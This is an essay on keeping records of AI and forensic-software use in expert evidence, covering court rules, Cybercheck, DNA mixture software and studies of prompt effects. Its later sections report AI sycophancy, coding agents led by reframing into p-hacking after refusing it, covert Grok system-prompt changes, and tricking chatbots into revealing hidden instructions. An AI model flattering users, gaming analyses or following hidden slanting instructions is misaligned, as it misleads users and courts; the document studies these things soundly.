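Both disputes arose after the experts had done their work, but a written rule can apply before the first prompt. The strictest comes from New South Wales, where the Supreme Court issued Practice Note SC Gen 23 in January 2025. The state's Land and Environment Court issued a closely matching note the following month. The clauses discussed here are from the Land and Environment Court's note, published by the NSW Department of Communities and Justice as *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025).

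An expert there needs the court's permission before using generative AI to "draft or prepare the content" of any part of a report. An expert who gets permission must keep a record of how they used the program and attach it to the report. The note gives prompts, default values and variables as examples of what to record. The last two presumably include settings such as temperature.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026) took a lighter approach in April 2026, requiring no permission to use AI. A report must disclose the use of AI "to summarise or analyse information upon which a witness relies", to create images or recordings, or in any other way likely to affect whether the court admits the evidence or how it uses that evidence. The disclosure goes at the start of the document and should say as concisely as possible where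 and how the author used AI. The court also expects people to be able to explain what AI they used, how and for what purpose, but it does not tell them to save their prompts.

England has only a proposal. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, an interim report for public consultation, suggests that lawyers should have to declare any AI-generated evidence they ask the court to rely on. The working group's remit originally covered only lawyers' use of AI, and the group asked to extend it to experts' use of AI in their reports. The group was wary of declarations about AI in pleadings, the documents that set out each side's case. It thought that AI would soon be so deeply built into legal software that people would struggle to say when they had used it, and that declarations might prompt more questions and cause delay.

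| Clause | New South Wales | Federal Court of Australia | England and Wales (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Needed before AI drafts or prepares any of the report | Not needed | The main proposal is a declaration, not a permission |
| What the request for permission must cover | The proposed use and its benefit, the program and version, its privacy settings, and the documents the expert will submit to it | – | – |
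| Statement to the other side | Which parts AI helped to prepare, with program and version | Where and how the author used AI | That AI generated evidence, declared by the lawyers |
| Prompts and settings | Keep a record and attach it | Be able to explain the use if asked | No log in the main proposal |
| Way out | The court can waive the record, for example if it is voluminous or unnecessary | Some uses need no disclosure | No declaration for administrative uses such as transcription or spell checking |

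In the United States, written rules on AI have mostly concerned what lawyers file. The Civil Justice Council cites an order by Pennsylvania magistrate judge José Arteaga that requires anyone filing an AI-assisted paper in his cases to identify the AI-generated portions, the tool and how they used it. ACEDS explains that under a Florida rule that took effect in June 2026, whoever signs a filing vouches that its legal authorities exist but need not mention AI. Neither the order nor the rule is aimed at the prompts behind an expert's opinion.

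### Trying the rules on both experts

Of the three rules, only the New South Wales one could have produced the missing Connecticut log, because it would have required Kaurov to save his prompts from the start. It is less clear whether the rule would have applied to him. The same note lets people use AI for "the summarising or review of documents" without permission, and it exempts work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting a witness's evidence. CLF would have said that sorting Shell's documents was both. Shell could have answered that the note's own examples of AI use in expert reports include searching "very large data sets". Shell's argument is probably stronger, but a cautious expert should not have to guess. If CLF won, Kaurov would have had no duty to keep a record, because he would not have needed permission and the duty applies only to experts who have obtained it.

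The Australian federal rule covers this kind of sorting more plainly. Oreskes relied on documents that a model had selected by analysing a larger collection, and even if that were not "analysis", the selection could easily affect what a court makes of her opinion. But all the rule would have required in her report is a short statement of where and how she used AI, and the report already contained something close to that. Shell would have been no better off. The expectation that people can explain their use of AI would have given the court a reason to question Kaurov, who could have answered from memory. (Ranson, the expert in *Weber* who had forgotten what he asked Copilot, would have failed even this test.)

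Under the English proposal, there might have been no statement. The AI selected existing documents for Oreskes, so CLF could say that the AI had generated no evidence. Sorting thousands of documents is hardly an administrative use like spell checking either, so it fits neither category well.

Autenrieth's case is easier because all the rules cover a chatbot that writes parts of an expert's report. In New South Wales, he would have had to ask a judge first and describe what he planned to do. He would surely have described it in more neutral terms than he used with ChatGPT, but if the judge had agreed, the attached record should have included the "0% at fault" prompt. In the Federal Court of Australia, the other side would have received a sentence or two saying that he had used ChatGPT to draft certain sections. In England, 3M's lawyers would make the declaration, and they could not safely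 make it or leave it out without first asking their expert what he had done. Neither statement would reveal the prompt, but either would give an opponent reason to look for it.

If an expert ignores the disclosure rule, the opponent has to find out some other way. The Houston lawyers had a deposition, which has no routine equivalent in Australian or English civil procedure. In an American federal court, however, 3M could have argued that much of the 350 pages was drafts, which Rule 26 protects. Farrish's reasoning would not necessarily defeat that argument, because the tool in his case selected documents and did not write the report.

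The New South Wales clause has two weaknesses of its own. Its examples of what to record are all inputs to the program, and it does not mention outputs. An expert could list every prompt and leave out every answer, and then nobody could compare ChatGPT's text with the signed report. The exemption is also broader than it needs to be. A judge might well consider 350 pages voluminous, and the wording can excuse the expert from keeping the record as well as from attaching it. Length can justify not attaching the conversations to a report, but it is a poor reason to let an expert delete them, since a file of that size is easy to store, send and search.

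## Forensic tools whose results could not be reproduced

Adam Mosher also cited size as his reason for keeping almost no record of how his software placed suspects at crime scenes. Mosher founded Global Intelligence, a Canadian company that sells a service, Cybercheck, to American police. An investigator enters a few details about a case, and the system searches public internet data and returns a report linking a suspect to a place and time. According to Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024), the company charged as little as $309 a case. Mosher testified in November 2022 that 345 agencies had run about 24,000 searches since 2017.

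### Cybercheck and the two identical reports

In August 2020, gunmen in Akron, Ohio, shot at a family getting out of a car and killed Tyree Halsell, who was 20 months old. Detectives came to suspect Phillip Mendoza. They got warrants for his phone's location data and for Google's records of devices near the scene, but neither placed him there. Two years later, the Cybercheck system returned a three-page report that did place him there. According to the report, Mendoza's "cyber profile" (the names, email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers that the system links to one person) had contacted two wireless devices near the house after 9 pm. The report listed the accuracy of this finding as 93.13%.

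Mendoza's lawyer, Donald Malarcik, found that the report was for the wrong day. The shooting happened on August 2, but someone at the police department had apparently typed August 20. A second report later appeared with the correct date but was otherwise identical, including the devices, the time of day and the 93.13% figure. Global Intelligence stands by both reports. One of its employees told Wired that it is "not uncommon" to find the same profile with the same device on a different date.

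The typing error amounted to an experiment in which the date changed, the other inputs stayed the same and so did the result. It seems more likely that the date had little or no effect on the result than that Mendoza was in the same spot at the same time on both evenings. A dated source for either contact would help settle the question, but Mosher has testified that the system does not record where its data come from, how it connects items or how it calculates the accuracy figure. It keeps only the information it treats as relevant, all of which goes into the report. The system supposedly counts contradictory information, such as a sign that an email address belongs to somebody else, towards the accuracy figure, but does not keep it.

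Mosher told a Texas court that saving everything the system searches would take zettabytes (trillions of gigabytes), but an opponent could check the Mendoza report with much less data. The report depends on a few identifiers and two wireless devices, and for each of them the opponent needs a copy of the source and the date the system retrieved it. Saving the discarded contradictions would take more space, but probably not much more, because they concern one suspect.

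He also testified that a skilled investigator given a Cybercheck report would "come up with the exact same results" from public data. If that were true, opponents could check the results without the company's help. But Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training company whose courses Mosher has taken, told Wired that finding out when a device contacted a wireless network requires intercepting the signal or seeing the logs of the device or network, and neither is public.

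Investigators who tried to confirm other Cybercheck reports often failed. An email provider told Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation that an address in one report had never existed. In Aurora, Colorado, a router supposedly tied a suspect to a house, but someone who had lived there for more than 20 years had never owned the router. A Texas report rated 97.25% accurate depended on a printer that nobody could locate by the time of the hearing. However, Aurora's police called Cybercheck beneficial in two of five cases, and an Ohio prosecutor said some of its findings matched what detectives had found themselves.

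The accuracy ratings are also hard to reconcile with Mosher's account of his results. He testified that only one of about 2,900 searches for a suspect's location was wrong. If a rating of 93.13% meant a 93.13% chance of being right, and other reports had similar ratings, about 200 of those searches should have been wrong. At 97.25%, the number would still be about 80. Either the rating measures something else or the company missed many errors, and an opponent can't tell which without seeing the calculation.

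In the murder cases of Javion Rankin, Deair Wray, and Demetrius and Demonte Carr, several Ohio judges ruled that prosecutors could not use Cybercheck unless the defence could see its source code. In *State v. Carr* (2024), the Ohio Court of Appeals reversed the two orders that had excluded the state's evidence against the Carrs. According to Wired, the reasons for the reversal were unrelated to whether the technology works. In a Cybercheck appeal published by FindLaw, the trial judge had cited Criminal Rule 16(L), which covers court orders and penalties over discovery, so that appeal at least seems to have been about what prosecutors must hand over.

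The source code might have helped less than the judges expected. Malarcik says that experts in a separate case saw only a couple of hundred lines of code, which searched public websites, although Mosher had testified that there were a million. Even the complete code would not show what the system had retrieved about Mendoza.

Few judges ruled on Cybercheck's reliability. Prosecutors withdrew the Mendoza report two days before a hearing on the subject, and Mendoza later pleaded guilty. In Texas, prosecutors gave up halfway through such a hearing, before the defence could cross-examine Mosher. A New York judge excluded Cybercheck because prosecutors had not shown it to be reliable or well accepted, according to The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool*. But lawyers for two other Ohio defendants, Salah Mahdi and Adarus Black, did not challenge it. Both men were convicted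 of murder, and an appeals court upheld the convictions.

### How software interprets a DNA mixture

DNA laboratories, by contrast, keep data that others can analyse again. They examine about 20 places on the genome, called loci, where a short stretch of DNA repeats a different number of times in different people. Everyone has two versions of each locus, one from each parent, and scientists name them by the number of repeats, such as 11 and 14. A machine displays each version as a peak, with its height in relative fluorescence units (rfu). A bag or door handle may carry DNA from several people in such small amounts that some of their peaks do not appear, while noise produces false ones.

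Software for these mixtures compares two explanations of the peaks by calculating a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(peaks | the suspect contributed) / Pr(peaks | an unrelated person contributed instead)

A ratio above 1 supports the suspect's presence in the mixture, and one below 1 supports his absence. If the ratio is 1/24, the peaks are 24 times as probable without him as with him. (This does not mean that the odds against his having touched the object are 24 to 1, since those also depend on the other evidence.)

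In a simplified mixture of two people's DNA, where the first person's profile is already known, one locus might have faint extra peaks at 11 and 14. The program calculates how probable those peaks are for each pair of alleles the second person might have there, then weights each pair by how common it is.

| Second person's versions | Probability of these peaks | Share of population | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
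| 11 and 14 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| 11 and 11 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Any other pair | 0.001 | 0.97 | 0.001 |

The products add up to 0.015, the probability of the peaks if a random person contributed. For a suspect with versions 11 and 14, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.015 = 40. For a suspect with versions 12 and 15, it is 0.001 / 0.015, or about 1/15. The program multiplies the ratios from different loci, so three loci like the second example would give about 1/3,400.

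If the laboratory ignores every peak below 40 rfu and the two faint peaks are only 30 rfu high, the program no longer receives them. It then has to account for the possibility that the second person left too little DNA to register, which is about equally probable whatever versions that person has. The ratio for each suspect moves to about 1, so the locus no longer helps to distinguish them.

### Two programs and one plastic bag

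A threshold of this kind caused most of a dispute over a plastic bag of drugs in a California case. Analysts tested the packaging for DNA at the defendant's request. On one item, the program STRmix gave a ratio of 1/24, while its competitor TrueAllele gave between 1/1.2 million and 1/16.7 million, depending on the population used for comparison. Both results favoured the defendant, so the prosecution tried to exclude the DNA evidence. The judge never ruled, because the prosecutor dropped the more serious charge and the defendant accepted a plea deal.

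William Thompson, who had advised the prosecution, described the case in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (2023). He argued that when two programs give widely different interpretations of the same evidence, one or both may be untrustworthy. He also noted that the analyst had applied a 40 rfu threshold before running STRmix, so the programs had worked from different data.

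The developers of both programs replied. In their *Commentary on* Thompson's paper, Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) report that STRmix received 24 peaks and TrueAllele 210. Perlin's company, Cybergenetics, makes TrueAllele, which models the noise instead of cutting it off at a threshold. Perlin, Butt and Wilson also ran STRmix on the sample at ten thresholds from 0 to 90 rfu. STRmix's developers ran it at 25 rfu for *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023).

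| Threshold for STRmix | Peaks used | Likelihood ratio | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 rfu | 11 | 1/3.35 | Perlin and colleagues |
| 40 rfu | 24 | 1/24 | The analyst in the case |
| 25 rfu | – | about 1/125,000 | STRmix's developers |
| 20 rfu | 38 | 1/30.5 million | Perlin and colleagues |
| 10 rfu | 54 | 1/4.8 million | Perlin and colleagues |

These results all come from one program and one sample, and all point away from the defendant, but the weakest and strongest differ by a factor of about nine million. At 10 rfu, STRmix's result fell within the range that TrueAllele had reported. Perlin and colleagues conclude that more data gave more information. That is broadly right, but STRmix returned a weaker result at 10 rfu than at 20, despite having 16 more peaks. The extra peaks may have included noise, or real signals that happened to fit the defendant.

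The ratio also depended on the assumed number of contributors. The analyst had assumed two, and Thompson thought it wise to try three. When STRmix's developers did so at 25 rfu, the ratio went from about 1/125,000 to 1/20. They looked for signs of a third person down to 10 rfu and found none, so they regard assuming three as unjustified. The analyst had also reported only the lower end of STRmix's estimated range. Thompson pointed out that this is the opposite of caution when the ratio is below 1, because the lower end is then the stronger exclusion. The developers replied that STRmix did not give its users the upper end.

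They also rejected Thompson's advice that analysts should repeat low-level cases at several thresholds. Laboratories choose a threshold when they validate their equipment, and changing it during a case looks like an attempt to get a better number. The new results also wouldn't show which threshold was right, because nobody knows whose DNA is on the bag. Only tests on samples with known contributors could show that. They borrowed a comparison with weather forecasting from the forensic scientist Charles Berger. Two conflicting forecasts show only that forecasts can differ, but a long record of each forecaster's successes gives a reason to prefer one.

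These are good reasons not to let the analyst choose among thresholds after seeing the results, but they are weaker objections to an opponent's reruns. An opponent can show that the strength of a conclusion depends on the threshold without knowing which threshold is right. A judge told that the answer was 1/24 would want to know that a different setting changes it to one in several million.

The replies show the value of a good record. Both groups could trace the gap because the peak data and settings had survived, and STRmix's developers got limited access to the raw file. The reports given to the court had left out how much the answer depended on those settings. As *When algorithms testify* points out, the analyst still makes the important decisions in these programs, so a record of only the program's output is missing part of the method.

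Disagreements of this size are unusual. A review, *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, reports that STRmix and another program, EuroForMix, generally agree on mixtures to within a factor of ten. But programs sometimes disagree about whether the evidence supports a match at all. STRmix's developers report that in the New York murder prosecution of Oral Hillary, their program gave a ratio of about 300,000 in favour of a match. They quote an email in which Perlin wrote that TrueAllele had found no statistical support for a match, and they suggest that different thresholds may explain this disagreement too.

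### Examiners who change their minds

Human examiners also have a threshold for calling something a match, but it is harder to write down than a number such as 40 rfu. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues had 72 examiners each re-compare 25 pairs of prints they had first compared about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger and 90.1% of their decisions that the prints came from different fingers. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive".

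The examiners had made four false matches on these pairs the first time and repeated none of them, but they repeated 30% of their false exclusions. A second look would therefore have caught some serious errors, although four false matches are too few to say how often. Examiners also changed their decisions more often on comparisons they rated as difficult. An opponent cannot tell from a report that contains only the word "match" whether the comparison was difficult. Recording the difficulty and the features that the examiner marked on each print would show where a second examiner is most likely to disagree.

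An examiner's knowledge of the case can also affect the results. In *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics* (Sunde and Dror, 2021), 53 examiners analysed the same digital evidence file. Some received background information that suggested guilt or innocence. Those given information suggesting innocence tended to find fewer traces in the file. Even examiners with the same background information differed in their findings and conclusions.

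An opponent who gets a copy of the file can repeat the search and perhaps find what the first examiner missed. To learn whether the background information influenced the first examiner, the opponent would also need the emails and conversations in which the police described the case. The rules on expert instructions cover these communications, which here may affect what the expert sees even before the expert interprets it.

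### Letting the opponent choose the inputs

Even if nobody can explain how a program reached an answer, an opponent can still test how often it errs on similar material. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) proposes that criminal defence lawyers be able to run such tests on inputs they choose.

Abebe and colleagues doubt that source code review and published validation studies are enough. Reading source code can uncover a programming mistake, but measuring the program's error rate requires running it. Validation studies do measure error rates, but often with the developer's involvement: Perlin co-wrote seven of the eight TrueAllele studies that one review listed. Even an independent study may use samples unlike the one in the case. They imagine a program that is always right on 99% of DNA mixtures and always wrong on the remaining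 1%. Its high average accuracy would not help a defendant whose sample falls in the 1%.

Their method, robust adversarial testing, has a short definition. Let A be the program, let F be a family of distributions Q, each describing one kind of input, and let "check" be a test that returns pass or fail. The program passes if

check(A, Q) = Pass for every Q in F.

A single failure is enough to fail the program. The defence chooses both F and the check, in three steps:

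- It gathers samples whose true answers are known, such as the several hundred mixtures in a public database called ProvedIt.
- It picks features of the defendant's sample and selects test samples that share them. If the defendant's sample contains 100 picograms of DNA, one test set might contain those with 95 to 105, and another might also match the number of contributors.
- It chooses a measure, such as how often the program wrongly includes someone who did not contribute, and the highest rate it will accept.

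Suppose a program makes 20 false inclusions in 1,000 test mixtures, an error rate of 2%. If 40 of those mixtures resemble the defendant's in the amount of DNA and the number of contributors, and 12 of the errors occurred in those 40, the error rate for samples like the defendant's is 30%.

The proposal gives the defence a lot of power, perhaps too much. Researchers have identified more than 20 features that affect DNA software, and 20 features can be paired in 190 ways. If a sound program had a 1% chance of failing each test by chance, and the tests were independent, it would pass a test of every pair only about 15% of the time. Real test sets would overlap, so this is a rough figure. Under the proposal, a program also fails if a test set is too small to give a confident estimate, and a few hundred mixtures will not fill many narrow sets. Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that an excessive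 family of tests would rule out all statistical software. To prevent this, they rely partly on the rules of evidence, which let a court exclude irrelevant tests.

Requiring the defence to name its tests before running them and to disclose every result would also help. Otherwise a lawyer could try hundreds of combinations and present only the one that failed, which is the same kind of selective reporting that opponents rightly suspect experts of.

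Cybercheck would have been fairly easy to test in this way. The defence could have entered people whose whereabouts on certain nights were well documented, and then entered the wrong dates on purpose. Neither test requires source code or zettabytes of storage, though both require access to the working system. A similar test would work for the AI document search in the Connecticut case. With access to the prompts, Shell's lawyers could have run them on documents they had already sorted and counted the relevant ones that the model missed.

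### Proposed Rule 707: whether a jury may hear the result

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to be based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. It does not clearly cover a program's output presented to a jury without an expert, for instance by a technician who ran the program but does not know how it works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap and published it for comment in August 2025. The draft applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert if the same conclusion from a human witness would have been expert testimony.

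*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes mixed responses to the rule. A few commentators thought it premature because they saw no problem yet to solve. Many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some wanted the other side to receive notice. There was also disagreement over whether AI evidence should ever be admissible without an expert to vouch for it, since good validation tests might show its reliability just as well.

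The committee rewrote the rule to cover "a product of artificial intelligence". It kept the condition that the evidence would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. The party offering it would have to establish that it

- will help the judge or jury,
- is based on sufficient facts or data,
- is the product of reliable principles and methods, and
- reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case.

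That party would ordinarily need an expert to explain to the court how the system reliably produced the evidence, though the judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. It would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. This is slightly odd, because a rule about evidence offered without an expert would usually require one. But the expert would be there to satisfy the judge, and the jury might still see the output without hearing from an expert.

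On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to take the new version forward for now. Such a large revision would need a second round of public comment, and the committee preferred to have specialists in technology and law examine it first, at its fall meeting. The committee did not decide whether any rule was necessary. Furman reported this to the parent committee on federal court rules at its June meeting.

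Rule 707 would not have applied to Ranson, Oreskes or Autenrieth, because each of them was an expert witness. The same goes for a DNA analyst who testifies about STRmix, or for Mosher if prosecutors call him as an expert. Rule 702 already governs such witnesses in federal court. (The Ohio cases were in state courts, which have their own rules.)

The draft's explanatory note comes close to recommending a provenance record. Under the note, judges should review "what records the system keeps, what is deleted", whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opposing party has access to the system and has received the kind of information that a human expert would have to disclose. Cybercheck would do badly on nearly all of these points.

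But a judge weighs these factors when deciding whether to admit a result, and none of them requires anyone to save anything or hand it over. Under the note, a party can also overcome the problem of an inexplicable system with validation studies that show a low error rate. A court could therefore admit an answer even though nobody had kept the inputs or the earlier runs. A court can also order disclosure before it decides on admission, as in the Connecticut case, and a log given to an opponent may later lead a judge to exclude the opinion.

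The note suggests that once the output is in front of a jury, an opponent might attack it by showing "prior inconsistencies", much as a lawyer confronts a witness with an earlier statement. For AI output, that means producing an earlier answer that conflicts with the one in evidence. The opponent would have to get that answer through the ordinary discovery rules, which would work only if the other side had kept it.

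## How wording, hidden instructions and unreported attempts change a result

An expert who hands over the genuine final prompt and answer may still have left out most of what shaped that answer. The final prompt might be only "write this up as a balanced two-page report", with the slanted instructions several messages earlier. The product may have added instructions that the expert never saw. The expert may also have run a dozen chats and handed over only the one that went well. Whether an opponent should press for the missing material depends on how much it could have changed the result, which several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured.

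### Rewording a question and revealing a view

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning often has little effect on recent models' answers. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 questions, many of them about what to deal with first. Two other models checked the rewrites, and both accepted 262. Across the four models tested on both versions, the overall pattern of choices showed no statistically reliable shift. But individual answers can change in opposite directions without shifting the overall pattern, and an opponent usually cares about one answer. The effect also varies by task. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), rewording the instructions to simulated study participants changed the simulation's score by up to 13.3 percentage points, though changing the simulation's design had a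 larger effect.

Small differences in wording matter more when they reveal what the user thinks. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, from naming a cat to choosing a job, and allowed only yes or no as an answer. Either option was defensible in each decision, and Parikh asked about both so that a model's own preference cancelled out. When the user first announced a choice ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?"), agreement rose by 24 points on average compared with the plain question, with increases in 105 of the 106 models.

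Other cues had less obvious effects. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew about 27 points more agreement than the same sentence ending in "right?". Many newer models agree less when a user adds "right?" than when the user asks neutrally. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less with "right?" but 48 points more with "I've settled on it". With such a model, "I've concluded that the clause is ambiguous. Is that the better reading?" may well push harder toward agreement than "The clause is ambiguous, right?", though an opponent reading an expert's prompts would probably challenge the "right?" version and overlook the other.

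Even neutral wordings of the same question can get different answers. Models said yes 48% of the time to "Is Luna the better choice?", 31% when the prompt also named the alternative, and 71% to "Should I go with Luna?". An opponent therefore learns little from an expert's report that a model endorsed a judgement unless they can also see the question. The models had to give one-word answers to questions without a correct answer, so the percentages are a poor guide to what happens when a model looks up a date. They are more relevant to judgement calls, which experts are often paid to make.

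Models also defer to users on questions that have correct answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. In another experiment, on medical and mathematical questions, models abandoned a correct answer in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that such rates combine how strongly the user influences the model with how strongly the model initially favored its answer. A user's opinion will therefore distort answers most on close questions, which are also the ones people litigate.

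Different wordings of a request for validation can have similar effects. *SyPS* (2026) reports that asking for validation raised a measure of sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) by about 0.22 on one dataset, and that paraphrases of the request raised it by about 0.20. Models can also favor users who don't state a view outright. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares how seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged people's accounts of their own conflicts. When the models answered the person directly, their verdicts tended to shift from blaming that person to clearing them. An expert who types "my client" may get a similarly favorable answer.

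Instructions about how to read the evidence can have a much larger effect. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model fixed summaries of four sets of statistical results and asked for 30 reports on each set under each of four instructions. One instruction was neutral, and the others asked for honesty, the best case that the findings mattered, or "brutally critical" scrutiny. None asked for a false statement. A second model judged each report against the correct interpretation. The table gives the share of reports whose conclusion was wrong.

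| What the data showed | Neutral | Honest | Best case | Brutally critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An apparent effect with another cause | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, in a large enough sample | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| No clear effect, in a sample too small to tell | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

With the real effect, the critical instruction led the model to find reasons, such as the sample size, to distrust a sound result. The 100% is more surprising because most of those reports erred in the opposite direction from the request, saying too confidently that there was no effect. The exact figure deserves some caution, since some experts might call that a fault of emphasis and the judge was itself a language model. The second row is encouraging. Its results included a failed robustness check, which may have left the model less room to argue.

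An expert hired to discredit a study could instruct an AI to be critical and get a report that reads as careful scepticism. An opponent with the prompt could replace that instruction with a neutral one and compare the two reports. Searching a log for crude requests would catch less than this comparison. Balani and Panda describe an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. When the request described the search for such results as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents tried one statistical model after another.

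### When the choice of model and prompt reverses a finding

Researchers increasingly use language models to label large collections of text, and then run statistics on the labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. The study repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, using 18 models and 199 prompts. In one task, the model decides whether sentences in British party manifestos take a left-wing or right-wing position on the economy. A researcher might then test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. The study tested 2,361 such hypotheses and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

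They call a wrong conclusion caused by the setup "LLM hacking", whether or not anyone intended it. Let φ be one reasonable setup, meaning a choice of model, prompt and settings, and let Φ be all the reasonable setups. L(φ) is 1 if the setup leads to a wrong conclusion and 0 if it does not. Then

risk = the average of L(φ) over all φ in Φ

feasibility = 1 if L(φ) = 1 for at least one φ in Φ, and 0 otherwise.

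Risk describes an honest researcher who picks one sensible setup. It was about 31% for the best models and about 50% for the smallest, giving equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Feasibility describes a researcher who keeps trying setups until one gives the desired result. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one setup produced one in 94.4% of cases. Where there was a real difference, at least one setup hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed its direction in 68.3%.

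The 94.4% partly reflects very small models that a reviewer might reject. With only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7%, which still gives a determined researcher good odds. Some of the instability comes from the conventional cut-off for statistical significance, because a few changed labels can push a borderline result across it. Error rates were highest near the cut-off but remained substantial far from it. The models were current in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

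In the study by Baumann and colleagues, general features of the prompt, such as its level of detail and whether it included examples, accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation. The labelling task and how close the result was to the cut-off mattered far more. An opponent should therefore ask which other models the author tried, as well as which other prompts.

Sorting Shell's documents in the Connecticut case was a similar task. An easy way to check such work is to have people label a sample. Baumann and colleagues found false positives in about 10% of cases when they used only 100 human labels and no model, and in 30–40% when they mixed human and model labels without correcting for the model's errors.

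### Instructions the user cannot see

Before a user types anything, the context may already contain text from several sources. The company's system prompt usually comes first. Custom instructions are preferences that the user writes once and the product adds to every new chat, such as "I am an expert witness for insurers. Be concise." Saved memory consists of details from earlier chats that the product stores and may add to later ones. If a user has told the chatbot for months that a certain claim is baseless, the memory may reveal that view even when the user asks a neutral question. A stated choice had a large effect on Parikh's models, so the memory could matter more than the user's prompt.

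Users can copy their custom instructions. They may also be able to copy the list of saved memories, but the list can change after the answer is given, and the product may not show which memories it used. Users usually cannot get the system prompt. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a news report from May 2025, listed xAI and Anthropic among the few major AI companies it had checked that published their system prompts. Even if a court orders an expert to hand over everything he or she has, it will not get a system prompt that only the company holds.

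People have sometimes tricked chatbots into repeating their hidden instructions. The same report mentions Microsoft's Bing chatbot, now Copilot, which had instructions to keep its internal name, "Sydney", secret. But a chatbot's account of its instructions may be incomplete or wrong, like Copilot's answers to Schopf about its own reliability.

A hidden instruction came to light in May 2025 when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa to users of the social network X who had not asked about it. According to an xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat, someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the change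 had bypassed xAI's review process.

A user who saved every prompt and reply that day would have had a complete record of the conversation, but it would not have explained the replies. Rerunning the prompt after xAI fixed the problem would probably have given an ordinary answer, which might have made the saved one look forged.

*xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that in February 2025 Grok had an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed it after users noticed. This earlier incident is more worrying for an opponent than the one in May. The May instruction was easy to notice because the replies were irrelevant, but an instruction to leave out certain sources can produce an answer that looks normal.

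xAI responded to the May incident by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and promised a log of changes. With a dated history, an opponent can look up the published prompt for the day of an answer and test whether it matters. This is a real improvement, but it depends on the published text matching what the product used. An employee who can bypass the review process might bypass publication too. Publication also doesn't settle what caused a particular answer. The Decoder (2025) reported that when Grok questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust, xAI did not clarify whether the May 14 change was responsible.

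An expert can avoid much of this by switching off memory, clearing the custom instructions and noting the exact time of each answer. Using an API is better, because the expert normally writes the system prompt and can save it. If the work is already done, an opponent can run the prompt several times in the ordinary product and several times through the API. A consistent difference would suggest that something the product adds affects the answer, although the product and the API may also be using different models.

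### How repeated attempts produce a favourable answer

Suppose each attempt has a probability p of giving the answer the author wants, even though that answer is wrong. The probability that one attempt fails to give it is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all k of them fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the probability of at least one favourable answer is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model gives an answer one time in ten (p = 0.10), the probability that the answer appears at least once in 20 attempts (k = 20) is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. With seven attempts, the odds are already slightly better than even.

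Unreported attempts weaken a favourable answer as evidence, and the likelihood ratio used for DNA evidence shows by how much. Suppose the model gives the favourable answer 80% of the time when the claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false. If the author makes one attempt and gets that answer, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 in favour of the claim. If the author makes 20 attempts and reports a favourable one, the chance of getting at least one such answer is almost 100% if the claim is true and 88% if it is false. The ratio drops to about 1 / 0.88 ≈ 1.14, which makes the answer nearly worthless as evidence. The reported prompt and answer are identical in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from them which ratio applies.

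The 20 attempts might be repeats of one prompt, whose answer can change by chance, or 20 different wordings. With repeats, an opponent who runs the prompt several more times should find the favourable answer is rare. With different wordings, the selected prompt may give the favourable answer every time. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, warn that such a result can look reproducible even though the researcher chose the setup because it gave that result.

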